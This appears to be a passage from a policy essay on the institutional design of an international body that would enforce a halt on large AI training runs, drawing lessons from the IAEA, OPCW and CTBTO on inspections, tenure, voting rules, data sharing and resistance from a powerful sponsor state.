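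The halt body's powers would also go further than inspection. When the IAEA reports a breach, other governments decide what to do, and they can ignore a report they think is mistaken. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could order a training run to pause, and the Council could limit the world's production of AI chips. The draft also allows for hardware that would let the Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify their use. A mistaken or corrupt order to disable chips would do damage before any government had time to weigh the evidence. Intruders who broke into the system might also be able to disable chips.

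Because the Council decides by consensus, it could not use the remote switch on American or Chinese chips unless the country concerned agreed, but it could disable any other country's chips without that country's consent.

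## Which protections would hold under pressure?

The founders of a halt body would not have to adopt the veto that would shield American and Chinese chips from MIRI's remote switch. Other agencies and courts have tried rules that make it harder for one government to stop an inspection, suppress a finding or dismiss an inconvenient official. Only a few of these rules have been tested by a determined great power, so predictions about how they would work in a halt body rest largely on inference.

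### A single term and a hearing before dismissal

A single term removes a head's reason to please the governments that could grant a second one. The best evidence that this matters comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which has one judge for each member country, who also sits on cases against that country. Judges could seek reappointment until 2010, when the court moved to a single nine-year term. The change also applied to judges already in office, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after. The judges' tendency to favour their own countries fell significantly. *Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) also found that, after the change, more of the opinions judges wrote separately from the main ruling criticized their own country and fewer defended it.

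A single term also removes a reward for good work. Hermansen and Naurin's *Holding Judges to Account* (2022) finds that renewable terms at the EU's Court of Justice encourage judges to perform well and make them answerable to the governments that appoint them. But *Shaping the bench*, also by Hermansen and Naurin, finds that governments there consider a judge's ideology as well as influence when deciding on reappointment, and that secret voting does not protect judges whose ideology they dislike. Governments can therefore use reappointment to punish independent judges as well as to reward hard-working ones. Vaubel, who worries about self-serving officials, would probably want them to keep that power. A single term looks better for an inspectorate, because its findings matter most when they are unwelcome, although members might have to put up with a lazy head for years.

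Members would still need a way to dismiss a corrupt head. Alter notes that states protect international judges' salaries and allow their dismissal only for egregious acts. At the European Court of Human Rights, two thirds of the other judges must agree to dismiss a judge. José Bustani, the head of the OPCW, had access to a tribunal, but it ruled fifteen months after the members had dismissed him. A halt body could require the tribunal to rule first. Members would bring charges, the tribunal would hear them within, say, sixty days, and the head would leave only if the tribunal upheld them.

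These rules would not cover what governments can do outside the agency. Stiansen's *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* points out that governments may reward loyal judges with other posts. Governments can also punish officials directly. The United States has no power to shorten the single nine-year term of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, but in February 2025 it imposed financial sanctions on him and barred him from the country. A long single term also makes the initial appointment more important, so powerful states would try harder to install a friendly candidate, as American diplomats thought they had done with Yukiya Amano.

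### Inspections that go ahead unless most members object

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The Director-General must notify the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it within 12 hours, which requires three quarters of all its members to consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Diplomats call this reverse voting. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

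The negotiators of the nuclear test-ban treaty disagreed about how on-site inspections should be authorized. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, some wanted a "red-light" system, in which an inspection would start unless the council stopped it, and others wanted a "green-light" system, in which the council would have to approve it first. They chose the green-light system, and at least 30 of the council's 51 members must approve an inspection within 96 hours. The default changes to red-light once inspectors are on site. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days and can then continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop them.

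The IAEA Board's vote on Iran in June 2025 can illustrate the difference. Of the 35 members, 19 voted in favour, 3 voted against, and the rest abstained or did not vote. Suppose they had been deciding whether inspectors could enter a suspected site.

| Rule | What it requires on a board of 35 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse voting, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention | 27 votes to stop the inspection | Goes ahead |
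| Majority of votes cast, as at the IAEA | More votes for than against | Goes ahead |
| The test-ban treaty's share of the council | 21 votes in favour | Blocked |
| Consensus, as in MIRI's draft | No objections | Blocked |

Governments that fear a great power often abstain, as 43 did when the United States moved to dismiss Bustani. Abstentions count against an inspection under the test-ban rule but in favour of it under reverse voting. A state that wanted to keep inspectors out under reverse voting would have to persuade 27 governments to vote openly against the inspection.

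But no government has ever tested reverse voting. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records that no member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Members have instead asked for specially arranged missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. The staff cannot open an investigation themselves (OPCW, 2025), so a government has to make the accusation in its own name and risk retaliation. It may also fear that an unsuccessful search would appear to clear a guilty state. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

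A yearly quota would make inspections less insulting. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without alleging a violation. The visits were routine for nine years, until they stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. If a halt body's inspectors had a quota and chose the sites themselves, no government would need to accuse another to get a site inspected. People who fear slack would object that zealous staff could harass a company they disliked. A small quota, and a three-quarters vote to stop an abusive visit, would partly answer that objection.

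National law is a bigger weakness. The United States belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a 1998 U.S. law lets the President refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security. The government must also obtain a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection without consent, and the OPCW may not send samples out of the country for analysis. The convention's supporters feared that other countries would copy these exceptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). A halt treaty could require every member to pass a law admitting inspectors before receiving any benefits, but a member's legislature could later repeal that law.

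A government can also cause delay by neglecting paperwork. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not told it where inspectors could enter their country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

### Separating facts, judgments and penalties

After a challenge inspection, the inspectors report what they found and how much access they had. The Director-General must promptly send the report to every member, so the Executive Council cannot withhold it. The Council then considers whether a breach has occurred and can recommend penalties to the conference of all members. The test-ban treaty limits its staff more strictly by barring them from stating any conclusion about whether a country has complied.

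This separation makes it harder for overzealous staff to find a country guilty, or for a powerful state to get what it wants by influencing one official. But it also means that accurate findings may never lead to a judgment. From 2015 a joint team of the UN and the OPCW named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, until Russia ended its mandate with a veto in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to give the job to the organization's own staff. The staff have since blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, which has drawn much fiercer accusations of bias from Russia.

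A panel of judges with long terms, like the tribunal ControlAI proposes, would be better suited to judging breaches of a halt. It could decide whether a training run exceeded the limit, while governments still set the limit, as Majone's argument about conflicts of value requires. Defenders of member control would dislike that member governments could not overrule the judges. A realist would object that the verdict changes nothing unless strong states want to enforce it.

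### Data that reaches every member

The test-ban organization, the CTBTO, shares its measurements as well as its reports. More than 300 stations monitor tremors, underwater and atmospheric sound, and radioactive particles in the air. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, member states receive automatic lists of events one, four and six hours after they happen, and a version checked by analysts within two days. They can also see all the raw data, and the organization gives software and training to countries that lack the means to analyse it. A powerful state therefore gains little by persuading the organization's head to soften a report, because every other member can check the readings.

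A recent dispute tested this system. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. CTBTO (2026) said its network had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, the size at which the network can reliably identify a test, so the organization could not determine their cause. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, independently found a signal but could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

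Both governments used the organization's work. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* reports that an American official cited a station in Kazakhstan that belongs to the shared network. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) publicized an earlier statement by the organization's head that the network had detected nothing consistent with a weapons test. The shared data narrowed the dispute, since neither side could invent or hide the tremors, but could not settle it. VCDNP (2026) notes that the organization cannot investigate further without on-site inspections, and that the time since the alleged test makes investigation harder. Inspections must wait until the treaty is in force, which requires nine more ratifications. These include ratification by the United States and China, so both governments had themselves withheld the best means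 of resolving their dispute.

The stations also belong to the countries that host them. In August 2019, days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations stopped sending data, though every member could at least see that the data had stopped.

A halt body could share counts of chips, electricity use and records of computation in the same way, but full records might reveal a dangerous training method, a company's secrets or a target for bombing. One possible compromise, which no agency has tried, is to send all members a short report at once on how much computation each site used and whether anyone refused access. The report would come with a digital fingerprint of the full record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. A few examiners from several countries, including a rival of the inspected state, would hold the full record. In a dispute,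 the judges could open it and check it against the fingerprint. This would expose later tampering but not a false reading at the source, and India or Brazil would still have to trust the examiners.

### A second set of observers

Independent checks by states guard against an agency that has been captured or has run out of money. The test-ban treaty lets a government base an inspection request on information it has gathered itself, as long as its methods were consistent with international law. During the negotiations, some governments objected that only rich countries have much intelligence of their own, but the United States insisted on the provision.

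A second check is most valuable when people distrust the first. In the earlier example of a suspected site, people who thought there was an even chance that a sponsor had ordered the alarm put the chance of a breach at 31%. Suppose a trusted observer who is as accurate as the honest inspectors then examines the same site independently. Their estimate would rise to 89% if this observer also raised an alarm and fall to under 5% otherwise.

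The calculation assumes that the second observer has separate evidence and no reason to repeat the first one's conclusion. A neutral country's finding could do much to support an alarm that people suspected the United States of ordering, but American intelligence could not. Since few neutral countries could track chips on their own, a halt body might pay universities in several of them to repeat some of its measurements. On Lall's argument, this could also protect the body, because partners with real work at stake may defend an agency against interference. However, governments may prefer their own intelligence to the agency's findings, as the United States did over Iraq.

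### Limits on staff, and protection for those who speak up

The OPCW normally limits its inspectors to seven years, which prevents a permanent staff from developing interests of its own. But the agency reports that the limit makes it hard to keep the right mix of specialists and to pass on what they know. In November 2024 members let the Director-General rehire former inspectors. In March 2025 they also allowed him, in exceptional cases, to open other posts to rehiring for a second seven years. People who understand the largest training runs are far harder to find than chemists, so a halt body would probably have to relax such a rule sooner than the OPCW did.

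Narrower limits would sacrifice less expertise. The body could bar staff on loan from governments or companies from joining inspection teams or drafting rules, require employees to sell their AI shares, and make inspectors wait before joining an AI company. A waiting period is fairer if the body pays inspectors during it. If an inspector serves for seven years and then draws full salary for two more, the salary bill rises by two sevenths, or about 29%. These rules would be less effective against moves into government jobs. The body could stop paying a former inspector who became a minister at home, but it could not prevent the appointment.

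Scher and colleagues list whistleblowers as one way to find hidden chips and check that nobody is doing banned research. Whistleblowers are more useful when more people know the secret. If 200 people work on a hidden project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If AI systems do most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. Whistleblowers may therefore become less useful as AI research becomes more automated.

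Treaty language cannot protect someone whom a government regards as a traitor. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Members of a halt body could promise asylum and an income to people who report a breach, but those people would have to get out of the country first.

The agency's staff also need a way to object. In 2019, leaked documents showed that some OPCW inspectors disagreed with the organization's report on the Douma attack. Russia used the leaks to attack the report, and an inquiry for the OPCW later found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. If dissenters could attach a signed objection to a report, members would see the disagreement in context. The accused state would certainly quote the objection, just as it can quote a leaked one.

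### An end date

An expiry date protects members against staff who want to prolong a halt after the danger has passed. The NPT, which took effect in 1970, required its parties to decide by majority vote after 25 years how long to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely (Hall, *30 years later*, 2026). New START expired in February 2026. That week a senior American official called its limits "no longer relevant", because one nuclear power was rapidly building up its arsenal and another had weapons that the treaty did not cover (Grenada Chronicle, *No evidence to support US claim China conducted nuclear blast test*, 2026). Expiry let both parties to New START abandon the limits without withdrawing from the treaty.

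Frequent renewal would make a long halt less likely to last, even if each vote looked safe. A halt with five-year terms needs four renewals to last 25 years. If each has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that all four pass is only about 66%. Companies would also stockpile chips and hire engineers as each renewal date approached, and a government that saw its rival's companies preparing would be less willing to renew. By Majone's reasoning, a short-lived promise would also do little for credibility.

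The voting rule matters as much as the length of the term. States negotiated the test ban in the Conference on Disarmament, where a consensus rule prevented its adoption in August 1996. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the following month by 158 votes to 3. If renewing a halt required only a majority of all members, neither the United States nor China could end it alone. Outside scientists could advise on whether the danger had passed, since the halt body's staff would have an interest in the answer. If the renewal vote failed, inspections could continue through a two-year wind-down, so that nobody could gain a lead by immediately starting a giant training run.

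### What happens when nobody can agree

One institution could combine these protections, but this is an inference, since no agency has ever had all of them. Governments would set the training limit by a two-thirds vote. An inspectorate, led by a head serving a single nine-year term, would measure computation and visit sites. A panel of judges would rule on breaches and on any charges against the head. Member governments would apply penalties agreed in advance. Dues would fund the body, with no member paying more than 22% of the total, and a reserve would cover twelve months of spending.

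The important choice is the default when members cannot agree or are afraid to vote. In this design, the inspection goes ahead, the report reaches everyone, the head stays in office and the limit remains in force. A powerful state would have to win votes to change any of these, whereas at the International Maritime Organization the United States needed only a delay.

The expiry date has the opposite effect, because a state that wants to escape the halt can wait for that date and frighten others into abstaining from the renewal vote. But without an expiry date, members who thought the danger had passed would need two thirds of the votes to end the halt. No rule removes this conflict, but a first term of ten years would make renewal votes rare and seems a reasonable compromise.

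A fixed limit weakens as training methods improve, so the head could have the power to lower it for 30 days, as in MIRI's draft. Keeping it lower for longer would need the two-thirds vote, so a group of lenient states could block that.

People who fear slack would dislike most of these defaults, because the defaults also make honest mistakes hard to stop. The expiry date and the governments' control over the limit are concessions to that concern. Stone would worry more about the strongest member, which has little reason to stay in a body that can overrule it on the question it cares about most.

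### A sponsor demands an exemption

Suppose the largest contributor, which pays 22% of the budget and hosts many of the biggest data centres, wants to train a military model far above the limit.

The government first asks the head of the inspectorate, in private, to classify the project as permitted. The head cannot serve a second term, and so can refuse without risking reappointment. A head who owed the job to this government might agree, but the site's computation would still appear in the report to all members, and observers in neutral countries could see how much electricity the site used.

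The sponsor then asks the members for an exemption and threatens those who oppose it with tariffs and visa bans. The two-thirds requirement makes such threats less effective, though no voting rule can prevent them. The American campaign against the shipping charge in 2025 won 57 of 106 votes, or 54%. A similar share here would fall short of two-thirds and leave the limit in place.

Next, the sponsor stops paying. The reserve would last about 55 months if everyone else paid on time. The OPCW was in a weaker position in November 2026. Deutsch reported that it might have to pause its work on banned munitions in Syria because of a shortfall caused largely by missing American payments.

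When the sponsor starts the training run anyway, a rival requests a challenge inspection. The sponsor would need 27 votes on the 35-member council to block the inspection and cannot get them. The inspectors arrive at the data centre, and guards turn them away under a national security law like the American one.

The right of entry is probably the first protection to fail. The rules on votes, tenure and money work inside the agency, but the data centre is on the sponsor's territory. If the treaty treated a refusal of entry as a breach in itself, the judges could rule within days without examining any chips, and every member would know what had happened.

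How much this helps depends on the size of the run. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in a week. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 of them would reach MIRI's upper limit of 10²⁴ in less than three hours. A run a thousand times larger would take the same chips nearly four months, and longer in practice, because chips rarely work at full speed. A refusal on the first day would therefore come too late to stop a small violation, but would give other governments months to respond to the largest ones.

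They could stop supplying the sponsor with advanced chips, memory or the machines that make them. This would hurt the sponsor's next project more than its current one, for which it already has the chips. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would bear much of the cost. At least two of them depend on the United States for their defence, so they might well refuse if the United States were the sponsor.

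Finally, the sponsor threatens to leave. Stone's theory predicts that the other members will quietly grant the exemption, because a halt with one exception seems better than no halt. That reasoning works at the IMF, where a favour to one borrower does not oblige the Fund to help the next. In a halt, the sponsor's main rival would demand an exemption too, and once both had one, the limit would bind only countries that were never close to exceeding it.

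If the members hold firm, the sponsor can leave and continue training. Rules cannot stop a government that has the chips and engineers and is willing to accept the consequences, nor can they make other governments impose them. At most, the protections could let those governments learn of the project while it is still running, from a source they have reason to believe.
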